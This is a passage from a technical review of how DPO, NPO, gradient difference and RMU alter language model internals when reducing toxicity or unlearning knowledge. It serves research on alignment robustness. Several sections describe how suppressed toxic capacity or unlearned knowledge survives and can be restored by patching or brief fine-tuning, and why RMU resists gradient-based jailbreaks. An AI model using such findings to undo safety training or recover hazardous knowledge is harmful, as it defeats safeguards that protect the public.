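Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made that comparison for GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B. They first looked for toxicity in the models without safety training. Using 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the last layer's hidden state, averaged over each comment's tokens. The probe amounts to a single vector w, and a state that points further along w counts as more toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

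They then selected the 128 MLP value vectors closest in direction to w. Many of these raise the probability of swear words or insults when their coefficients are positive. A value vector together with its coefficient is often called a neuron, and these are the "toxic neurons" in the later debate. Subtracting one of these vectors from GPT-2's last hidden state lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

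The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The clean continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the toxic one came from steering GPT-2's generation with the probe w. This method conveniently produces matched pairs, but it means w helped define what the model was trained against. Pairs written by people might have pushed the model in other directions as well.

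DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama-2. The weights hardly changed, with every set of parameters keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original. The toxic value vectors also remained almost unchanged, but their coefficients fell.

In GPT-2, Lee, Bai and colleagues traced this fall to the hidden states arriving at the toxic neurons. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic value vectors, DPO had shifted the hidden state by a similar vector across prompts, which they call an offset. The offset moves the state out of the region that activates the toxic neuron, so the neuron stays inactive even though its weights are intact.

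The offset came from many small changes to value vectors in earlier MLPs, most of which pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. They still produced it because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative coefficient instead of zero, which reverses the direction of the change. Suppose training changes a value vector by (0, −0.01) and its coefficient is −0.1. The MLP's output then changes by (0, 0.001). A thousand such neurons together change the output by (0, 1), the size of the whole edit in the earlier four-layer example.

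Llama-2 did not show this pattern. Its MLPs compute each coefficient as the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and both numbers fell for the toxic neurons. The paper's best-known idea, a distributed offset that avoids toxic regions, is therefore a finding about GPT-2. For Llama-2, there is evidence that the toxic neurons became less active, but no comparable account of how earlier layers caused this.

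Lee, Bai and colleagues also reversed the change in GPT-2 by intervening on a handful of toxic neurons, which raised toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. In Llama-2, similar interventions undid at most about half of the reduction. These results are good evidence that the capacity for toxic text survived DPO, but weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed it, because turning up a toxic neuron may produce toxic text however the suppression worked.

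One proposed reason DPO spreads its changes thinly is its penalty for departing from the reference model. Earlier fine-tuning experiments on synthetic tasks had no such penalty and produced concentrated changes in late layers. Those experiments also differed from the DPO experiments in task and training data, so the role of the penalty is still a conjecture.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

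If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, then reducing them in the original model should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, which they trained with 24,576 toxic and non-toxic pairs of the same kind. For each model, they fitted a probe as before and picked the 256 value vectors closest to it. They averaged the coefficients of these neurons in the DPO-trained model over the same 1,199 prompts, with 20 generated tokens per prompt. They then set the neurons' coefficients in the original model to those averages and scored the text it generated.

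| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's reduction from the 256 | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

(The scores come from a different classifier from the one Lee, Bai and colleagues used, so GPT-2's figures do not match across the two studies.)

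The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. A stricter selection kept only neurons whose value vectors visibly promote toxic words. This left 3 to 59 neurons per model, which account for 0.4% to 20%. Both shares are highest in GPT-2, the small model that both studies used and on which the original explanation was mainly developed. That explanation seems to fit GPT-2 better than newer models.

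To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues gave every MLP neuron a score for how much less toxicity it contributes after DPO:

Δᵢ = (cᵢvᵢ − cᵢ′vᵢ′) · w / ‖w‖

Here cᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's average coefficient and value vector before DPO, and the primes mark the same quantities afterwards. The dot product keeps only the part of the neuron's output that lies along the toxic direction. If vᵢ has length 1 and points exactly along w, and its coefficient falls from 0.10 to 0.09, then Δᵢ is 0.01. If vᵢ instead points exactly against w and its coefficient rises from −0.10 to −0.09, Δᵢ is also 0.01, because a negative coefficient on an opposing vector adds toxicity, and a coefficient closer to zero adds less.

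Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive score, and the others contributed more toxicity than before. DPO's effect along w was what remained after these opposing changes partly cancelled. The value vectors themselves kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, so nearly all of the movement was in the coefficients. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons with positive scores into four groups:

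| Value vector | Coefficient before DPO | How the coefficient moves | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along w | Positive | Down, towards zero | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Along w | Negative | Down, away from zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Against w | Positive | Up, away from zero | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Against w | Negative | Up, towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The toxic neurons from the first account belong in the top row. Patching all four groups into the original model produced 85% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Gemma and more than 100% in the other two models. Patching can exceed DPO's reduction because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted in the wrong direction.

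The four groups cover every combination of signs for the value vector and the coefficient, so together they contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction, about 239,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues therefore found that more than half of the MLP neurons, selected for how they moved, are together enough to produce the effect, rather than finding four small mechanisms. Toxic neurons are individually influential but too few to account for most of the effect. In GPT-2, the 256 toxic neurons account for nearly a quarter of it, though the four groups contain 57,501 neurons.

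A second experiment is more persuasive because it uses no information from the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons in each group most aligned with the probe, then lowered their coefficients by 1% if their value vectors pointed along w and raised them by 1% if they pointed against it. Toxicity matched DPO's in Llama-3.1-8B and was lower than DPO's in the other three models. Tiny shifts across a large part of the network can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, at least when they all push in the same direction.

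Both studies measured F1, the overlap between the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the real one, and both interventions lowered it. In Llama-3.1-8B, F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.221 after DPO, 0.207 after patching the four groups and 0.196 after the 1% edit. DPO did worst of the three on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. It raised the logarithm of perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, roughly doubling perplexity, while the 1% edit raised the logarithm only to 1.96 and patching left it at 1.94. The figure for patching is surprising if the patch held half of the coefficients at fixed averages. The DPO result also shows that small weight changes do not guarantee local effects on behaviour.

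The two accounts agree that DPO makes small, widely spread changes to the weights and that toxic neurons become less active. They disagree about how those changes make the text less toxic. An offset that begins in early layers stays in the residual stream through to the output, so it can make toxic words less likely directly as well as by making toxic neurons less active. Based on Yang and colleagues' measurements, most of the effect in the larger models seems not to pass through the toxic neurons. However, those measurements use a single toxicity direction. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, many neurons reduced it along one and increased it along another.

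In their data, net reductions along w were negligible in roughly the first ten layers and largest in late ones, but the probe came from the last layer. Early layers may represent toxicity along other directions, so a last-layer probe could miss much of what they do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of probe may explain part of the trend.

### Middle layers or last layers?

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used activation patching to find which layers carry the effect of tuning. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer base model, with its tuned counterpart on 80 pairs of responses from a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how much more probable the base model made the preferred response than the rejected one, then copied one layer's hidden states from the tuned model into the base model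 to see how far that layer could shift the preference. The middle layers had the most effect, with a peak at layer 8, while early and late layers had little.

The tuned model is the public Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The figure captions describe it as a DPO model, but the methods section attributes it to supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. The comparison therefore covers every difference between the base model and the finished assistant, so it cannot show that DPO caused the peak at layer 8.

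The small effect in late layers is also odd. If the patch replaced the whole state at every token, patching the last layer should almost exactly reproduce the tuned model's preferences, since only the final normalisation and output matrix remain. A weak effect there and a strong one at layer 8 would mean that the model patched at layer 8 prefers the better response more strongly than the tuned model does. Some of the peak might then come from combining mismatched layers from two models.

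Chaudhury's supporting regression has a similar problem. It predicts the patching effect from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer, and it keeps only layer 8 as a predictor. But the coefficient is −0.18, so pairs with a larger difference at layer 8 tended to show a smaller gain. The result singles out layer 8 but doesn't support the idea that more change there brings more alignment.

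Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *SPINAL*, place the change at the other end of the middle, in the last ten layers. They compared base and DPO-trained models from five families and tracked two properties of the hidden states. One is a spectral exponent, which describes whether the states for different prompts vary mostly along a few directions or along many. The other uses the logit lens to turn each layer's hidden state into a set of token probabilities, p, and compares it with the next layer's, q:

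distance = 2 arccos( Σ √(p·q) )

The sum runs over tokens. The distance is 0 when the two layers give every token the same probability, and π when no token has a nonzero probability in both. A layer that turned a 50–50 split between two words into 90–10 would score about 0.93. Das and colleagues report that after DPO, the exponent rose in the last ten layers and these distances shrank, so the prediction changed more gradually from layer to layer.

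The window of ten layers was fixed in advance, so a positive total inside it shows that those layers changed, but not that they changed more than the others. The training gradients are better evidence. The last ten layers received between 56% and 64% of the gradient, depending on the model, whereas an even spread in a 30-layer network would give them a third. But gradient size doesn't directly measure how much the weights change, because common training algorithms rescale each step.

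The paper also contains errors that affect its main measure. The abstract defines the exponent as the steepness with which the spectrum falls, but the methods section defines it as the reciprocal of that steepness. A spectrum that falls as 1/k² has an exponent of 2 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second. Das and colleagues interpret a rise in the exponent as a sharper focus on a few directions, but under the definition in the methods section it would mean the reverse. Their summary score also doesn't match its stated formula. For Phi-2, the published components and weights give about 0.44, while the table lists 0.779. Das and colleagues call their method a diagnostic and "not a causal proof", but these problems make it hard to rely on even as a description.

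Taking both findings at face value for a moment, why would one study point to the middle and the other to the end?

The data probably don't explain the difference, since both studies used preference data from the AI company Anthropic. But they used different positions in the text. Chaudhury scored complete responses, while Das and colleagues measured hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

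Model family doesn't explain the difference well either. Das and colleagues also compare Llama-3.2-3B with its Instruct version, the larger counterparts of Chaudhury's pair, and again find the biggest spectral changes in late layers. But the number of layers matters a good deal. In Chaudhury's 16-layer model, the last ten layers are more than half of the network and include layer 8, so the two papers' findings would be consistent for that model if the SPINAL window were applied to it.

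The two results probably differ mostly because the methods measure different things. Patching tests which states are enough to shift a preference. The SPINAL distances measure how predictions change from one layer to the next, and predictions settle near the output. A change that begins in the middle layers and travels up the residual stream could produce both results. This would also fit the detoxification study by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, where DPO changed the weights in late layers most, while the drift in hidden states was weak and widely spread.

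Other work suggests that the location of the change also varies between models. *GRAFT* compares four instruction-tuned models with versions that then went through preference training, which is a cleaner comparison than base against Instruct. The change peaked at layer 14 in one architecture, layer 20 in another and layers 29 to 30 elsewhere. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on three models and found preferences easiest to decode in early-middle or middle-late layers. DPO made preferences harder to separate in two of the three, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, so the layer where a probe works best is not necessarily one that DPO improved.

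With this much variation, a single pair of models can show that a peak in the middle is possible, but not where preference training acts in general. Chaudhury acknowledges this limit. A stronger test would take several instruction-tuned checkpoints, train each with DPO alone, and patch every layer. Das and colleagues also propose running DPO twice, once with the last layers frozen and once with only those layers free to change.

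## Unlearning by penalising outputs: gradient difference, DPO and NPO

DPO needs a preferred response for every rejected one, but someone who wants a model to forget a book or a private record may have only the text to be removed. The simplest loss for this case runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training makes a text y more probable by lowering −log π(y|x), while gradient ascent raises this quantity on the forget set. Gradient difference adds a second term that trains normally on the retain set:

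L = E_forget[ log π(y|x) ] − λ E_retain[ log π(y|x) ]

E is an average over the set, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Hong and colleagues use the name "gradient difference" for a method with a different second term, a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on other text have moved from those of the reference model. Other papers treat this as a separate method, and the two can have quite different side effects.

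### Why NPO's gradient fades

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log π has no lower bound. If the model gives the right token probability p, the slope of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. In ordinary training p rises towards 1, so the slope shrinks and examples the model has learned have little further effect on the weights. In gradient ascent p falls towards 0 and the slope rises towards 1, so an example keeps producing large updates long after the model has forgotten it.

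Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improves briefly, then the model's general ability drops to almost nothing and it produces gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, keeps only the rejected response from the DPO loss:

L = (2/β) E_forget[ log( 1 + (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β ) ]

Its gradient for each example is the gradient ascent one multiplied by a weight:

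w = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start π equals π_ref, so w is 1 and the two methods take the same step. As the text becomes less probable, π shrinks while π_ref stays fixed, and the weight falls towards zero. How fast this happens depends on β:

| Probability of the text relative to the reference model | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.89 | 0.18 |
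| One thousandth | 0.67 | 0.002 |

These probabilities are for whole responses, so a 100-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely if each token's probability falls by about 7%. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO diverges more slowly than gradient ascent in a simple case, logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples. The distance the weights move grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

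They also tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the data, only NPO with a retain term kept most of its general ability while producing results that could not be distinguished from a retain model's by a statistical test. Unexpectedly, a moderate retain term also improved the forgetting. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the style of an answer while NPO removes the facts. All of these tests measure outputs, so they don't show which layers changed.

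### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

Hong and colleagues looked for the components responsible in Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They chose ten concepts per model, including Harry Potter and Star Wars for Llama, and eBay and diabetes for OLMo. They took the training passages from OLMo's pretraining data and from a public replica of Llama's, so the passages resembled the text from which the models had learned the concepts. They unlearned each concept with DPO and with their version of gradient difference, and averaged the results.

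They then restored one kind of component at a time, five layers at once. They took the MLP coefficients and attention outputs from the original model's run on the same text, and the value vectors from that model's weights.

The Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) measures how much of the change in the logits each restoration undoes:

KRS = 1 − MSE(restored, original) / MSE(unlearned, original)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two models' logits for the next token. A score of 0 means that the restoration did not help, and 1 means that the logits have returned to their original values. Because the differences are squared, a score of 0.8 leaves a typical error 45% as large as before. The score covers the whole vocabulary, so a high value doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

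| What they restored | KRS |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the value vectors still hold the knowledge and that unlearning changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the coefficients of the last few MLPs.

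### What the restored coefficients bring with them

The comparison between coefficients and value vectors is uneven because a coefficient in a late layer depends on everything the original model computed before it. By that point, the original model has identified the concept and largely determined its answer, so copying its coefficients transfers these results to the unlearned model. Restoring value vectors does not transfer them, and the unlearned model still multiplies the restored vectors by its own coefficients.

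In a hypothetical example, a single neuron's value vector has length 1 and points towards the old answer. Unlearning halves the vector and cuts its coefficient from 1 to 0, and the logits change in proportion to the neuron's output.

| Model | Coefficient | Length of value vector | Output | KRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Unlearned | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value vector restored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
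| Coefficient restored | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The scores resemble the published ones even though unlearning removed half of the value vector. A KRS near zero for value vectors therefore shows that restoring them is not enough on its own, but does not establish that training left them unchanged. They may well have changed very little, as they did under DPO in the toxicity studies, though a direct comparison of the weights would be better evidence. Hong and colleagues report such a comparison only for the output matrix and the normalisation layers, where cosine similarity stayed above 0.999.

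The high score for late coefficients has a similar weakness. Changes in earlier layers could have lowered those coefficients, as happened with GPT-2's toxic neurons. Copying enough of the original model's late activations would also restore its output even in a model that had lost the knowledge completely. Running the same test on a retain model would show how much of the 0.8 comes from the copying itself, though for something like Harry Potter this would require pretraining a model again without the relevant text.

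In a stricter version of the experiment, described in an appendix, Hong and colleagues restore one component while holding the other two at their unlearned values in the same layer and all later ones. The score for attention outputs falls to about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while the score for coefficients in the last three layers still reaches 0.8 or more. This shows that restoring attention had worked mostly by changing later MLP coefficients, so the two effects were not independent. However, the restored coefficients still come from the original model's run and carry what its earlier layers computed.

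A fairer test would restore only weights, including those that compute the coefficients, and let the unlearned model process the question by itself. If restoring the weights of the last few layers brought the answer back, that would be much stronger evidence that training had made the decisive change there.

### When unrelated answers change too

Hong and colleagues suspected that changes to late coefficients would affect more than the target concept. They compared each model's answers before and after unlearning to questions about the target and to 50 questions about other concepts. When the target was Harry Potter, the unrelated questions included some about Shakespeare's life. They tested DPO, NPO, NPO with a KL term and their version of gradient difference at the end of every training epoch.

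For all four methods, the more training lowered BLEU scores on the target questions about Harry Potter, the more it also lowered them on unrelated questions about Shakespeare. Part of the drop on unrelated questions could come from correct answers that were worded differently, but changing the wording of those answers is still a failure of behavioural locality.

The experiment does not show that late coefficients caused the side effects. Showing this would require a comparison, at the same level of forgetting, with a method that changes the value vectors or one that works in earlier layers.

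### Layer-by-layer changes in code models

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, compared eight unlearning methods on three code-completion models. The aim was to stop the models from suggesting deprecated functions, those a software library has marked as outdated. For each prompt, they first checked that the original model produced the deprecated function in at least one of five attempts.

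The table gives the percentage of completions that still contained the deprecated function, followed by the similarity between old and new completions on unrelated prompts. The similarity score is based on character edits, and 100 means identical text. In the last row, training replaced the deprecated completions with random ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder | StarCoder2 | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
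| No unlearning | 33.5 / – | 28.3 / – | 30.2 / – |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 / 54.9 | 11.2 / 86.6 | 4.8 / 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 4.0 / 71.8 | 13.5 / 91.3 | 9.3 / 72.0 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 / 96.3 | 3.8 / 87.2 | 2.0 / 82.8 |
| DPO | 10.7 / 93.8 | 13.1 / 93.2 | 10.3 / 90.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 / 93.0 | 15.1 / 99.7 | 14.1 / 90.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 / 15.8 | 0.3 / 14.6 | 0.4 / 43.4 |

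The method in the KL row is the closest match to what Hong and colleagues called gradient difference. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it caused about as much forgetting as true gradient difference but changed unrelated completions far more. The retain data probably helped, because Liu and colleagues used the original model's most frequent acceptable completions of the same prompts. Side effects evidently depend on the retain term as well as the penalty, so the joint decline that Hong and colleagues saw need not occur with every version of the method.

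Liu and colleagues then compared hidden states before and after unlearning in every layer. One measure tracked the main direction along which the states vary, and another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compared which inputs have similar states. Any changes were mostly in late layers, although earlier layers could also change because training updated small add-on matrices for the attention modules and MLPs throughout the network. Random labels caused the largest changes, which in StarCoder2 began in the middle layers.

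Gradient difference, DPO and NPO all stayed close to the original model, with similarities near 1 in every layer. Yet DPO and NPO left two to seven times as many deprecated completions as gradient difference did. On DeepSeek-Coder, gradient difference also disturbed unrelated completions more than the other two. So the similarity scores separate the most destructive methods from the rest, but they don't explain the differences among these three. (Such scores can also miss small changes that matter to the output.)

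Each method also ran with only one main setting. NPO used β = 1, so its gradient weight falls to 0.18 once a completion is a tenth as likely as it was before unlearning. This may be one reason NPO caused less forgetting, and a smaller β might have moved the hidden states further.

Changes in Fisher information were less concentrated, appearing in both early and late layers. Fisher information uses the squared gradient to measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of a parameter's importance, but it does not show which weights changed. The gradient for a weight in layer 3 passes through all later layers, so an edit to layer 30 can change the Fisher information of layer 3 even if the weights in layer 3 stay the same.

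The study also included AdaLoRA-L, an editing method that updates only selected layers and trains the model to give the modern replacement. It nearly eliminated the deprecated functions, but its scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming, fell from 51.8%, 31.7% and 57.3% to 4.3%, 7.3% and 0%. Gradient difference, which trained adapters throughout the network, kept the scores within a point of the originals. Restricting an update to a few layers therefore doesn't reliably protect other abilities, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction because the two methods have different objectives.

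### Reversible and irreversible change

Fine-tuning, like patching, can test whether knowledge survives unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) briefly fine-tuned unlearned models and measured how much performance returned. They call forgetting reversible if fine-tuning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins accuracy on the retain set. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

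In one experiment, Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, received 100 unlearning requests in a row for scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The table lists the forget score, then the retain score. The fine-tuning used the forget set. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

| Method | Learning rate | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
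|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.000005 | 3.6 / 3.1 | 81.2 / 65.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00003 | 9.7 / 2.3 | 2.2 / 2.6 |
| NPO | 0.000005 | about 50 / 52.3 | 82.7 / 65.5 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8 / 37.9 | 57.0 / 45.6 |

After unlearning, the two gradient difference models appear equally damaged, but only one recovers. NPO does less damage at both learning rates, as expected given that its gradient shrinks as unlearning proceeds. None of the four runs is selective, because performance on the retain set also falls. At a still lower learning rate, 0.000003, gradient difference has almost no effect on the forget set or the retain set.

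Fine-tuning on the forget set could teach the material again, so recovery after training on unrelated data is better evidence that some of it survived unlearning. In a gradient ascent run that had reduced forget accuracy to zero, fine-tuning on an equal amount of unrelated data raised it to 65.7%. Some of that accuracy presumably reflects general ability with English and code. Without a retain model, we can't tell how much depends on the original training on the forget set.

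Xu and colleagues relate reversibility to changes inside the model. After gradient ascent on a single unlearning request, the main direction of the hidden states changed little in any layer, though slightly more in the early and last ones. Forget accuracy still dropped by 13 to 21 points, depending on the learning rate. They explain that a small change near the logits can alter many predictions while leaving earlier hidden states intact. After many requests at a high learning rate, the hidden states moved far and did not return.

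Their theoretical account treats the network as a chain of layers that each multiply the signal. If every layer in a 32-layer chain changes the signal by 1%, and all the changes add up, the 32 individual effects total 0.32 and the 496 pairwise effects total about 0.05. If every layer changes it by 10%, the totals are 3.2 and about 5, so interactions between layers outweigh the individual effects. This explains how damage can grow suddenly with the learning rate. It doesn't prove that such damage is irreversible, and the chain leaves out attention and the residual stream.

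To summarise movement in the hidden states, Xu and colleagues project them onto the original model's two main directions of variation in each layer. They measure how far the average position has moved and take the mean over layers. They propose this distance as an early sign of whether a model can recover. It worked for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, but their results on other models are less tidy:

| Model and method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Mean distance | Forget accuracy after fine-tuning |
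|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 75.2 | 25.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 0.00006 | 20.6 | 1.3 | 43.6 |

Qwen3-14B moved ten times as far as Llama with gradient ascent and forgot almost nothing. The two Llama rows cast more doubt on the distance measure, because the model that moved less also recovered less. Distances depend on the scale of the hidden states, which may explain the gap between Qwen and Llama but not the reversal between the two Llama rows. Averaging over layers also hides where the change took place.

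Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of lasting, selective forgetting. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which selects influential weights and updates only those. After 50 unlearning requests, Yi-6B's accuracy was 27.8% on the forget set and 51.4% on the retain set, and training on unrelated data raised these only to 31.5% and 53.5%. The hidden states had moved about three times as far on the forget set as on the retain set. They call the result "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is needed because they did not retrain on the forget set in this test. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

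## Unlearning by steering one layer's hidden states: RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden states of one layer, which the experimenter chooses in advance, whereas gradient difference, DPO and NPO penalise a model's outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU as a way to remove dangerous knowledge. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for such knowledge in fields like biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Ideally, unlearning lowers the WMDP score to that level and leaves the MMLU score unchanged.

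### The forget and retain losses

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss as

L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the hidden state at the chosen layer in the model being trained, and h_ref(x) is the same state in the frozen reference model. The first term pulls the hidden states of forget text towards the target c·u, where u is a random direction, drawn once and fixed throughout training, and the steering coefficient c sets the target's length. The second term keeps the hidden states of retain text close to their values in the reference model, and α sets the weight of this term.

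That weight can be very large. Dang and colleagues use c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer chat model. With these values, a forget state that starts near zero contributes about 6.5², or 42, to the loss, and a retain state contributes as much after moving by only 0.19.

Each entry of the random direction u is drawn from the range 0 to 1, so none is negative, and two independent draws of u have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions drawn evenly from all possible ones would be almost at right angles. RMU's targets therefore all lie in one small region of that space.

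### From the chosen layer to the output

RMU usually trains only layer l and the two before it. This is a convention, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer, the trained layers and the coefficient as settings to tune separately. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, used these values:

| Model | Layers trained | Layer of the loss | c | Retain weight |
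|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 5–7 | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5–7 | 7 | 45 | 1,300 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8–10 | 10 | 460 | 350 |
| Yi-34B | 13–15 | 15 | 300 | 350 |

In all four models, the loss sits within about the first quarter of the network.

In Zephyr-7B, for example, layers 1 to 4 keep their weights, so their hidden states are identical to the reference model's. On forget text, layers 5 to 7 steer the residual stream towards c·u. Layers 8 to 32 also keep their weights, but if training succeeds perfectly, they receive the same vector at every forget token. The attention module in layer 8 then produces the same output whichever positions it attends to, because any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector. The MLP also receives identical inputs, so its coefficients no longer depend on the question, and the same is true of every layer up to the output.

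*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the consequence with questions about the jobs of an invented author's parents. If RMU moves the hidden states for both parents to the same point, the later layers have to process them the same way, so the model gives both parents the same occupation or no answer. The paper's own method, PINT, only requires the final hidden states to carry no information about the next token, so the model can still give a different wrong answer for each parent.

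RMU acts on every token in a forget text, whereas ROME targets the last token of a subject's name. RMU also leaves the value vectors in all layers after the chosen one unchanged. Any knowledge in those vectors remains in the weights, but the model no longer computes the coefficients needed to retrieve it.

The length of the target matters because later layers add their outputs to the full vector c·u in the residual stream, even though each module normalises its input and so responds only to its direction. In the four-layer example from earlier, suppose RMU replaces the state at layer 2 with (0, c), and layers 3 and 4 still add (1, 0) each. The final state is (2, c). After normalisation to length 1, the part that favours the old answer is 0.89 when c = 1 and 0.20 when c = 10, compared with 1 before the edit. A long target can therefore outweigh the outputs of later layers even if those layers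 work as before.

### Why confidence falls

Dang and colleagues wanted to explain why RMU models produce wrong or nonsensical answers on forget prompts. They assume that a forget token's state at layer l is c·u plus a small random error ε, and treat all the later layers as one function g. To a first approximation,

logits ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

where W is the output matrix and J contains the slopes of g at c·u. The first part is the same for every forget prompt, and the second is noise. Dang and colleagues expect logits of this kind to show low confidence.

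The formula explains why the prediction stops depending on the question, but it doesn't imply low confidence. W g(c·u) could strongly favour one wrong token, making the model confidently wrong every time. Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger c makes the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But u is fixed before training, so it doesn't vary from one prompt to the next.

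The evidence that RMU lowers a model's confidence is experimental. Researchers gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, had it generate 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest logit at every step. After RMU, these values were lower and less spread out. The highest logit is an imperfect measure of confidence, since adding the same number to all logits would raise it without changing any probability. Still, the result fits the garbled text that RMU models produce on such questions.

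The same analysis suggests why RMU resists some automated jailbreaks. These attacks use gradients to estimate how changing the prompt would affect the answer. If the state at layer l hardly depends on the prompt, the gradients are close to zero and give the attacker little guidance. Resistance to these attacks doesn't measure how much knowledge remains in the later layers.

### The coefficient has to suit the layer

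With c fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues varied the layer of Zephyr-7B where the loss was applied, from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, the hidden states of forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer, and training barely changed their length.

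The likely explanation is that the trained layers can only add to the residual stream. To turn a state h into c·u, they have to add c·u − h. This is nearly the same vector for every forget token when h is short relative to c·u, but when h is long, it is mostly −h, which differs at each token.

Dang and colleagues propose Adaptive RMU, which sets the length of the target for each text to β‖h_ref(x)‖, a fixed multiple of the original state's length. The table shows a simple case where the trained layers add the target at right angles to the original state and cancel none of that state. The last two columns give the cosine similarity between the resulting state and u.

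| Length of original state | RMU target, c = 6.5 | Adaptive target, β = 5 | Similarity with RMU | Similarity with adaptive RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

In the experiments, adaptive RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP biology questions by a further 13.1 points on average when the loss was at layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6 points at layers 11 to 31. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already works well, the gain was smaller and had a price:

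| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
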